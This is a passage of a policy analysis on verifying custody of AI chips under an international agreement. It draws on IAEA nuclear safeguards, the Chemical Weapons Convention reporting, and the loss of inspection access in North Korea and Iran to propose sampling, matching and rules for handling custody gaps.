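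Accounts of bulk nuclear material almost never balance exactly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that leave the material intact have an uncertainty of 1–10%, and laboratory analysis typically 0.1–1%. For a whole plant's accounts, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% in uranium enrichment, 1% in plutonium reprocessing and 25% in a separate waste store. A reprocessing plant that handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium between stocktakes would have an uncertainty of about 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly a bomb's worth. The IAEA typically tests whether the gap between recorded and measured amounts exceeds two or three times its uncertainty, so a thief can try to keep each theft inside that margin. The IAEA also adds up the gaps over several periods, because repeated thefts accumulate while random errors tend to cancel.

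Chips are counted individually, so a chip account has no margin for measurement error. The sender's and receiver's records should match exactly, and the glossary treats any difference for countable items as a problem to investigate. A host that wants to hide a missing chip has to falsify a record or give inspectors a substitute to count.

The sender's and receiver's totals can agree even when a server is missing. If one of 125 servers disappeared and the receiver accepted a stray one from another delivery, both would still count 125. Inspectors should therefore match the lists by serial number and treat every unmatched number as a difference, even when the totals agree.

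### How the IAEA matches nuclear transfers

The IAEA compares senders' and receivers' reports for every nuclear transfer that states declare to it, a process it calls transit matching.

1. **Sender's report.** The sending facility records the batch's name, weight and destination, and its government passes the record to the IAEA.
2. **Receiver's report.** The receiving facility records the receipt at the sender's weight and, ideally, under the sender's batch name.
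3. **Receiver's check.** The facility measures the material and enters any shipper-receiver difference as a separate adjustment. A code on each entry tells the IAEA whether the facility made its own measurement or relied on an earlier one made elsewhere.
4. **Matching.** The IAEA's software pairs shipments with receipts, and staff try to pair the rest by hand.
5. **Follow-up.** The IAEA sends governments lists of unmatched imports every quarter and a broader statement twice a year.

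The software matches transfers within a country much better than transfers between countries. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) gives a total of about 500,000 transfers a year, and the software could match about 95% of the domestic ones and 25% of the foreign ones. The paper does not give the number of foreign transfers, but if they were one in ten, staff would have had to match about 60,000 transfers a year by hand.

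When software fails to match a sender's record with a receiver's, the failure is rarely a sign of theft. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* explains that receivers do not always repeat the sender's batch name, so the software has no shared label to search for. Nuclear-weapon states report voluntarily, and one side of a transfer may report it while the other does not. In February 2016, Gilligan and colleagues held a workshop where officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, worked on typical problems. In one, the sender had entered the code of a facility that had already closed. In another, a ship broke down and returned to port, so nobody would ever receive the reported shipment.

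Some delay between the two reports is normal. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014) notes that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must report within set times. The prototype that Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues describe in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (2019) allows 60 days between shipment and receipt before it lowers the score of a possible match. Gilligan and colleagues concluded that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do. They also warned against leaving matches open for months or even decades, because old discrepancies are harder to resolve.

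Chips should be easier to match than nuclear material because the sender and receiver can both identify an item by its serial number. A million chips shipped in loads of 1,000 would also make only 1,000 transfers, but those loads would contain 125,000 servers, each with its own entry. Staff would have to match about 6,000 of these entries by hand at the IAEA's domestic rate, and about 94,000 at its foreign rate. Agreeing on one electronic format before shipments begin would therefore save a lot of work. The 60-day allowance would be far too long for a 48-hour journey, and a deadline of one day after arrival seems reasonable.

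I would not copy the rule that receivers report the sender's figures. It makes matching easier, but a match then shows only that the sender and receiver are describing the same delivery. The evidence about quantity comes from the receiver's separate check. For chips, it would be better for staff at B to scan every server before seeing A's list, so that they could not copy it.

### Chemical imports and exports that disagree

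The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that two countries' records of the same trade can differ widely even when both are honest. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Every year, member states tell the OPCW how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they imported from and exported to each other country.

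According to the OPCW (2025), 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between states were declared for 2023. Of these, 807 were large enough that the rules required a declaration, and the sending and receiving states disagreed about 567 of those 807, or 70%. The disagreements involved 89 states. The share was almost the same four years earlier, at 71% (581 of 817).

The OPCW does not break the 567 down by cause. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two patterns. In the first, only one state declares the transfer. In the second, both declare it, but their figures differ by more than the declaration threshold. Since smaller differences do not count, rounding cannot explain the 70%.

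States also seem to report trade differently. The WTO mentions decisions by the convention's members to harmonise how they report imports and exports, with the aim of reducing discrepancies. Annual totals probably add to the discrepancies, because the sender and receiver could record a cargo in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January. Late declarations may also contribute, since only 76 of the 102 states that filed declarations for 2023 met the deadline.

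Reports of Schedule 1 transfers agree much more often. States declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. The number is small, and governments no doubt take more care with nerve agents than with industrial chemicals. Still, both governments report each Schedule 1 transfer individually, while for the other schedules they compare a year's totals.

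A chip agreement should follow the Schedule 1 model, and the MIRI draft's 14 days' notice of each transfer would make that possible. If states reported only annual totals and 70% of those totals disagreed, a diverted load would look the same as hundreds of innocent errors, and inspectors could not investigate every mismatch.

### Reconciling 125 servers with 124

Suppose site A compiled its list from a five-week-old register, and inspectors did not enrol the chips themselves. A's list shows 125 servers with 1,000 modules. Staff at B scan every chassis, start the servers and read the module numbers. They find 124 servers with 992 modules. The shipper-receiver difference is one server, or eight chips.

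Of the chassis serial numbers, 123 are on both lists, two are only on A's, and one is only on B's. Of the module serial numbers, 991 are on both lists, nine are only on A's, and one is only on B's. Three separate events could explain the unmatched numbers.

| Event | Left over on A's list | Left over on B's list | Can paper settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk at A mistyped a chassis number | 1 chassis | 1 chassis | Yes |
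| A technician replaced a module under warranty | 1 module | 1 module | Partly |
| A server did not arrive | 1 chassis, 8 modules | Nothing | No |

The mistyped number is the easiest to resolve. B's unexpected chassis contains the eight modules that A listed under one of its two leftover chassis numbers, so inspectors can conclude that it is the same server. With only chassis numbers, inspectors could not have told which of A's two servers had arrived under another number and which was missing. A then files a correction. The IAEA requires each correction to identify the entry it changes. The same rule would be sensible here, because without it a host could quietly rewrite its list.

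The replaced module was in a different server. A repair record from site A, dated after the last register update, would explain why site B found a new serial number. The maker can confirm that it supplied the new module and received the old one. If the suspect is a company independent of the maker, the maker's confirmation may be enough.

If a state might be diverting chips, inspectors should also find the old module. The IAEA's glossary warns that a facility can hide a diversion by recording false discards or losses that make its books balance. A host could similarly use a false warranty claim to hide the diversion of a chip. It could remove a working H100, report it as broken and install a replacement, and both lists would eventually agree. The MIRI draft treats broken chips as working ones, so the old module needs its own entry wherever it is now. Inspectors should also enrol the new module.

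The seals can narrow the search for the missing server, but no document can account for it, so the entry stays open until the server is found. The load left in 25 crates, each meant to hold five servers. If one crate contains only four and its seal is intact, the missing server probably never left site A, and inspectors should begin with the footage of the packing area. If the seal is broken, they should begin with the truck's stops.

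If inspectors had enrolled the chips at site A, they would have caught the typing error and the replacement before departure, and the missing server would have been the only remaining discrepancy.

### How many servers to open

Even if every serial number matched, some of the servers could be dummies. Inspectors can open a random sample, and the IAEA's formula gives its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

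Here n is the number of items to open and N the number in the load. β is the chance of missing the cheating altogether that inspectors are willing to accept. D is the number of false items in the smallest diversion they want to catch. They calculate it by dividing the quantity that matters by the quantity in each item and rounding up. If 40 missing chips would matter and each server holds eight, D is 5. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05:

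n = 125 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5)) ≈ 56.3, which rounds up to 57

The formula is an approximation. The exact chance that a sample of ten misses all five dummies is:

(115 × 114 × 113 × 112 × 111) ÷ (125 × 124 × 123 × 122 × 121) ≈ 0.65

Opening ten servers therefore finds at least one dummy about 35% of the time. By the same calculation, a 95% chance of finding one requires opening 56 servers, one fewer than the formula gives.

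| Dummies among 125 servers | Chance that opening 10 finds one | Servers to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 119 |
| 5 | 35% | 56 |
| 10 | 58% | 32 |
| 25 | 90% | 13 |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a dummy when they open one. That is reasonable for an empty chassis, which the IAEA would call a gross defect, but less so for a partial defect, such as a server with seven working modules and one fake. A host could steal the same 40 chips by taking one from each of 40 servers. Inspectors would then need to open only eight servers for a 95% chance of opening an altered one, but they would have to test every module in each server to detect the fake.

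Small samples are more likely to catch a host that cheats repeatedly. If five servers in every load were dummies and inspectors opened ten each time, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy by the eighth load. But by then the host could have diverted 320 chips. Opening more servers in the first few loads would limit that loss.

### When sender and receiver collude

Matching the two lists does not detect cheating if the sender and receiver have agreed on what to write. In the example shipment, Site A could list 125 servers, send 124, and have a clerk at Site B sign for 125. The host may own both sites, and a state can give orders to both. A seller and buyer can also cooperate, as with the false end-user documents in the Super Micro case.

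Matching lists are not evidence of honesty if the two sites could be colluding. If honest sites' lists match 95% of the time and colluding sites' lists always match, a perfect match is slightly more likely when the sites are colluding. Inspectors monitor facility B, which makes this fraud difficult there, but they may not be present when a host moves chips between two of its own sites.

Defenders of record matching have three replies, which work against different kinds of cheats. One is to collect records from outside the two sites. If one of 125 servers is missing, the carrier's weighbridge should show that the load is about 103 kilograms too light, and the maker, the insurer and a foreign customs service may each have their own count. A company would have to corrupt several of these sources, though a dummy server of the right weight would pass the weighbridge. A state can pressure domestic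 carriers and insurers, so foreign records are more valuable when the state is the suspect.

Inspectors can also have each site send its list directly to the technical body, with neither site seeing the other's list until both are in. B then cannot phone A about a missing server and adjust its list to match. This makes it harder to cover up a loss discovered on arrival, but it does not stop two sites that agreed on a false list before the trucks left.

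Opening servers at random works even against such a plan. The IAEA's glossary says that if a diverter removes material but leaves the accounts unchanged, inspectors can detect this only by measuring the containers. For chips, inspectors should choose which servers to open after both lists are final, so that neither site knows in advance which ones must be real. Random opening is essential if the suspect is a state, while the other two measures are cheap additions that mainly help against companies and dishonest staff.

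Opening servers at B, like the port checks in Syria, would reveal nothing about undeclared items. Baker describes how nuclear inspections that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, although all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

### Commercial secrets and shared ledgers

The lists may be sensitive, because a competitor who saw them could learn how many H100s a company owns and when it moves them. Inspectors need this information, but other companies and most other governments do not.

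The two sites can let outsiders confirm a match without showing them the lists. Each site converts every server's entry (the chassis number and the eight module numbers) into a digest, a short code that changes completely if a single digit of the entry changes. The sites publish only the digests. In the reconciliation above, 122 digests would match, leaving three on A's side and two on B's, and the sites would have to show inspectors only those five entries. An outsider might guess serial numbers and test them against the digests, so both sites should add a secret random value, which inspectors supply for each shipment, to each entry before calculating its digest. Inspectors should hold back A's digests until B has submitted its own.

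The sites could publish the digests on a shared ledger of the kind SEMI's standards describe. Frazar and colleagues built a prototype for nuclear transfers and tested it on simulated data. When a receiver reports a delivery, the prototype compares the report with all open shipments and scores each pair from 0 to 1, subtracting points for differences in weight, date and number of items. It labels the record as matched, partly matched or unmatched, and inspectors can see which difference lowered the score. A correction creates a new record and leaves the old one visible.

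The researchers expected three benefits: faster matching, scores that help inspectors decide where to look, and a record of the IAEA's decisions that nobody can secretly alter. They acknowledge that ordinary software could provide the first two, so only the third requires a ledger. Such a record could be valuable in an agreement between rivals, because a state might fear that the inspectorate would quietly change an entry under pressure from another government.

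The prototype also had a serious flaw, because it could find matches only if every state could read every other state's records. The researchers say this would not be feasible under today's safeguards system. They attribute the flaw to the software tool they used and suggest building on a different one.

A ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones, so if A and B both posted a digest for a server that did not exist, the digests would match. The ledger also cannot reveal chips that nobody entered, or show whether a listed chip was used in transit. If all parties trust the technical body to keep honest records, an ordinary database with signed entries would work as well and be simpler to run.

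## Recovering confidence after the chain is broken

Sooner or later a camera will fail, a crate will arrive with a cut seal, or a government will order inspectors to leave. Inspectors can then lose continuity of knowledge, which is their justified confidence that the chips are still the ones they verified. This loss does not prove that anyone cheated. How much confidence inspectors can recover depends on what they verified before the gap, what the host could have done during it, and what they can still measure.

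### Four grades of loss

| What went wrong | Known before | Possible since | Still measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vault camera fails for six hours | Which crates were in the vault, and that their seals were intact | Someone entered and opened or removed a crate | Every crate, seal and chip |
| A crate arrives with a broken seal | The identity of its 40 chips | Someone swapped, removed, altered or ran them | The identity of whatever is in the crate now |
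| A crate does not arrive | The identity of its 40 chips | Anything, including months of use elsewhere | Only the rest of the load, and outside records |
| The host expels the inspectors | The whole declared stock on their last day | Anything, including new chips and new sites | Only what is visible or recorded outside the country |

A camera failure is usually the mildest of these because the seals behind it still work. It can become serious if nobody repairs the camera, and a host can prevent repairs just by keeping technicians out. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* explains that the IAEA's equipment in Iran could not go more than three months without servicing. By 24 August 2021, three months had passed since inspectors last reached it, and Iran had not answered their requests. An agreement on chips would need a deadline for letting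 technicians in.

A host may also announce that it will break a seal. In December 2002 North Korea told the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras from all its nuclear facilities, and threatened to remove them itself if the agency was slow. The agency's director general replied that doing so would breach the safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA (2002). Under a rule like this, a host that breaks a seal on its own commits a violation even if nothing is missing.

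### North Korea since April 2009

In North Korea, inspectors never had a complete inventory that they trusted. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), the agency's Board of Governors found in April 1993 that it could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor a freeze at five facilities. They returned in July 2007 to check that facilities stayed shut down or sealed.

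On 14 April 2009, North Korea told IAEA inspectors that it was ending all cooperation. The next day the inspectors removed every IAEA seal and switched off the cameras, and on 16 April they left the country (IAEA, 2009). They have not returned.

Since then the agency has relied mainly on satellite images and other outside information. In the year to August 2024, it used signs such as cooling-water discharge to count 11 short shutdowns of Yongbyon's 5-megawatt reactor and a longer one of up to 26 days. In December 2023 it saw river ice melting near a newer reactor and concluded that the reactor had started up. But the agency says that without access it cannot confirm whether a facility is operating or what the work inside is for. Its 2024 report gives no estimate of how much plutonium or enriched uranium the country has made.

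The amount that inspectors would have to reconstruct is still growing. In a report of 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified a second uranium enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges. According to ExchangeMonitor (2026), the agency compared satellite images with state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un in June. The agency therefore relied partly on pictures that North Korea had chosen to publish. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* adds that an annex at Kangson, near the capital, appears to have started operating in January.

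Chips would be even harder to follow from outside. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment of a large data centre, but unplugged H100s in a vault give off no heat, and their serial numbers aren't visible in any satellite image.

### Iran since February 2021

In Iran, the IAEA lost its knowledge in stages, and at each stage it reported what it thought it could still reconstruct. The early losses concerned extra monitoring that Iran had accepted under a 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The table draws on two IAEA reports titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, from June and September 2022, and on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

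| Date | What the IAEA lost | What it said it could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2021 | Access to recordings, which stayed in Iran under IAEA seal while the equipment kept running | Continuity of knowledge, if Iran returned to the deal and released the recordings |
| June 2021 | Equipment and data at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj | Whether Iran's declarations agreed with the remaining data, but not full continuity |
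| 9–11 June 2022 | All 27 cameras installed under the deal, and two other monitoring systems | The same, if the equipment was back within three to four weeks |
| September 2022 | More than 12 weeks of data | Perhaps not even that, since "considerable challenges would remain" with full cooperation |
| 13 June 2025 | Access to the enriched uranium | An estimate of the stock on that day, and nothing about it since |

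After the incident at Karaj, the IAEA installed replacement cameras there in December 2021, but it could not be certain that nobody had made centrifuge parts in the meantime. From then on it offered only to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the recordings it had. A state could make parts while no camera was running, leave them out of its declaration, and still pass that check.

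When Iran had the 27 cameras removed, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the chance of reconstruction "very, very small". World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* also reports that about 40 other cameras were not affected, because Iran's basic safeguards agreement covered them. The agency was losing track of the centrifuges, but inspectors could still measure and account for the uranium that went through them. On 22 August 2022, for example, they verified 36.5 kilograms enriched up to 60% at one storage area.

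The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked the country's nuclear facilities. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98%, of the material enriched up to 60%. A year later, the agency could not give the stock's size, composition or location.

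On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer. The agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency's standard is to check highly enriched uranium every month, so a check was overdue within weeks.

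The IAEA regained some access in Iran, and in November 2025 it reported inspections at many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped work again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that the agency has since inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently on 12–15 September.

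Inspectors have no baseline for an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 19 November four Western powers told the IAEA's Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium "for a year and a half" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

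If Iran let inspectors in, they could weigh and analyse whatever uranium it showed them. If they found only 400 of the 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or in a hidden store.

### Five steps after a gap

According to the IAEA's September 2022 report, recovery in Iran would have required the agency to apply additional safeguards, obtain all of Iran's records, check that they were consistent, and find out whether the recordings under seal were complete and accurate. The same steps can be arranged in sequence for chips. Suppose a host shuts inspectors out of facility B for 30 days while the 1,000 H100s are in its vault, and then lets them return.

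1. Stop all movements. No server enters or leaves, and nobody repairs or destroys one. Inspectors seal everything as they find it, even before they know what it is, because each later movement would add a new question to the old ones.
2. Fix the last trusted inventory. This is the last list that inspectors verified themselves, not a newer one that the host wrote during the gap. They mark any entry that rests on the host's word, as the IAEA separates the 432.9 kilograms it verified from the 8 it only estimated.
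3. Re-identify the chips. Inspectors can test all 1,000 in a few days, with most of the time going on unpacking and starting servers. For a million chips in 125,000 servers, they would probably have to sample. By the IAEA's sampling formula, opening 300 servers gives a 95% chance of finding a dummy if 1,250 are dummies. If only five are, inspectors would have to open about 56,000.
4. Reconstruct the gap from other records. The vault cameras may have kept their own copies of pictures, the electricity company has meter readings, and carriers have delivery records. Inspectors need to check these for missing periods and ask who could have altered them.
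5. State the remaining uncertainty. If every chip matches but the other records are useless, the inspectors would report that all 1,000 chips are present, that their whereabouts for 30 days are unknown, and that they could have performed up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in FP8 at 50% utilisation. That is more than twice the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether.

The third step gives inspectors a new baseline from which continuity of knowledge can restart, but it does not fill the gap in the old record. Unless someone finds new evidence, inspectors will know no more about those 30 days five years later than they did on the day they returned.

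The host and inspectors may disagree over when the first step ends. A host that rents out its servers loses money every day they sit idle, while inspectors would like to keep everything frozen until they finish the fourth step. Inspectors could release each server as soon as its eight chips match, since the remaining questions are about the past and don't require the server to stay in place. Servers that fail the check would remain sealed.

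### What a matching chip leaves open

A matching fingerprint or signed answer shows that the returned chip is the one in the register, but not where it was or what it computed in the meantime. Similarly, according to Georgia Tech's account of nuclear inspections, access may not be enough for inspectors to clarify what happened while they were away.

If a state enriched the 60% uranium to 90% during the gap, inspectors could measure the change when they got it back. Use is harder to detect in a chip, because an H100 that spent a month training a model comes back with the same key and almost the same fingerprint.

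The harm can also continue after the chips are returned. Uranium that is back under seal is no longer available for a bomb, but the weights of a model trained during the gap can remain on a drive anywhere in the world. Recovering all 1,000 chips therefore limits only what the host can do next. Inspectors who suspect a secret training run will have to look for the model or for people who worked on it, and chip custody helps little with either.

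A match also does not prove that a chip is unaltered. Comparing firmware during attestation can expose unapproved versions, but someone could have changed the circuit board or added a device elsewhere in the server. After a long gap in custody, inspectors should compare the boards with photographs taken at enrolment.

Chips that are never recovered could be in a hidden stock. Suppose 960 of the 1,000 chips are in the vault and a crate holding the other 40 is missing. That is more than twice the 16 chips at which the MIRI draft begins to regulate a cluster. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate from the American supercomputing centre, 39 of the 40 would probably still work after five years. The missing chips should therefore stay on the register as working chips until inspectors find them or identify their remains.

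Inspectors also need to add up small losses. A host that lost one eight-chip server in each of 25 shipments would have 200 chips unaccounted for. If one of those chips later turned up in a repair shop, inspectors could identify it by its fingerprint and take it off the list of missing chips, but they would still have to assume that it might have been in use the whole time it was missing.

### Violation or accident

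An agreement needs a rule for gaps in custody that nobody can explain. One approach is to treat each gap as a violation. The host controls the site, the trucks and the staff, so it is in the best position to prevent gaps, and it could stage a robbery or a flat tyre to hide a diversion. A strict rule also gives the host a reason to pay for spare cameras and sturdy crates.

The other approach allows for accidents, because equipment fails. Moving a million chips in loads like the example would take 25,000 crate seals. If one in 1,000 fails by accident, 25 will break. If hosts also cheated on one load in 1,000, breaking one seal each time, the strict rule would accuse 25 honest hosts for each dishonest one. Governments would soon stop taking its findings seriously, and hosts might hide small failures they would otherwise have reported.

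Both attitudes appear in the argument over Iran, although the cause of that gap is known. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told its Board of Governors that the situation resulted from the American and Israeli attacks (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In February 2026 Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats. France, Germany, Britain and the United States took the stricter view in a September statement to the Board, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but argued that no technical or nuclear safety reason still prevented access and that safeguards obligations are not negotiable. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not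 proceed while the threats lasted.

The IAEA's position lies between these. It calls the situation after the attacks unprecedented and has offered to discuss new procedures that take account of Iran's security concerns, but it insists that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. On this view, the start of a gap has to be judged separately from its continuation. Bombing explains why inspectors left in June 2025, but it does much less to explain why, 17 months later, the agency has not received even a written report on where the uranium is.

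#### A late truck with one broken seal

Suppose one of the two trucks reaches facility B 12 hours late with a broken seal on one crate, and the driver blames a broken axle. A strict rule would make this a violation before anyone had opened the crate, while a lenient rule would let the crate into the vault on the strength of the garage's receipt. Under either rule, the parties would decide the matter without examining the 40 chips in the crate, which are the best evidence available.

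Inspectors can unpack the five servers and read all 40 chips within hours. If every chip matches, they have confirmed the chips' identity and only need to account for possible use. If an electronic seal shows that the crate was open only during the delay, the 40 chips could have performed at most 1.7 × 10²¹ operations in FP8 at 50% utilisation, about a sixth of the draft's lowest training threshold. If the seal keeps no log, inspectors have to count all 60 hours of the journey, but the total of 8.5 × 10²¹ operations is still below the threshold. They can add those operations to the host's account and accept the crate without deciding whether the axle story is true.

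If a server is missing, inspectors have good reason to reject an innocent explanation such as a broken axle. The same is true if the host refuses to let them open the crate, because an honest host would want the chips checked.

#### Gaps that keep happening

Suppose a host moves 20 loads a year. On five of them, the camera in site A's data hall fails for two hours after inspectors enroll the chips but before staff unplug the servers. Every chip later matches its enrollment record. In two hours, 1,000 H100s could perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations in FP8. That is below the lowest threshold, so a lenient rule that judged each failure alone would excuse all five. Together, the five failures would allow about 3.6 × 10²² operations, more than three times that threshold, if the host saved its progress between sessions.

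The number of failures is evidence too. If honest hosts had such a failure on 5% of loads, five or more in 20 loads would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. That justifies an investigation but does not prove wrongdoing, because among 100 honest hosts there would be about a one in four chance that at least one had that many failures in a year, and one faulty power supply could cause all five. A sensible response would be to replace the camera, add a second one on a separate power supply, and post an inspector in the hall for the next few loads. If the failures then move to whatever the inspector is not watching, an innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe.

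#### Deadlines for each grade

These cases favour a rule under which a gap in custody creates a duty to cooperate, and refusing to cooperate is the violation. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Gap | First response | When it becomes a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed camera | Repair it within a day, then check the seals and a sample of chips | The host blocks the repair or the check |
| Broken seal | Hold the crate and re-identify every chip within two days | The host refuses, or cannot account for a missing or substituted chip |
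| Missing crate | Halt further shipments, search, and count the chips as working | The host withholds records or access, or has not accounted for the crate after 30 days |
| Expelled inspectors | Demand their return and freeze all movements | Immediately |

The third row is hardest on an honest host, because real thieves may never be caught. A host that has opened its records and sites to the search could be allowed to accept a penalty, such as giving up 40 other chips, in place of the violation. The penalty would remove the profit from staging a theft, though it would not recover the missing crate.

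If the inspectors withdraw for their own safety, as they did from Iran, the last row should apply only once they say they are ready to return; otherwise, the host would be held responsible for somebody else's attack.

The technical body should be able to make the first response without a political vote. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and the four powers say the Board then postponed the next formal step for more than a year to give Iran further opportunities. The Board holds regular meetings only once a quarter, while 1,000 H100s running in FP8 could pass the draft's highest training threshold in 12 days.
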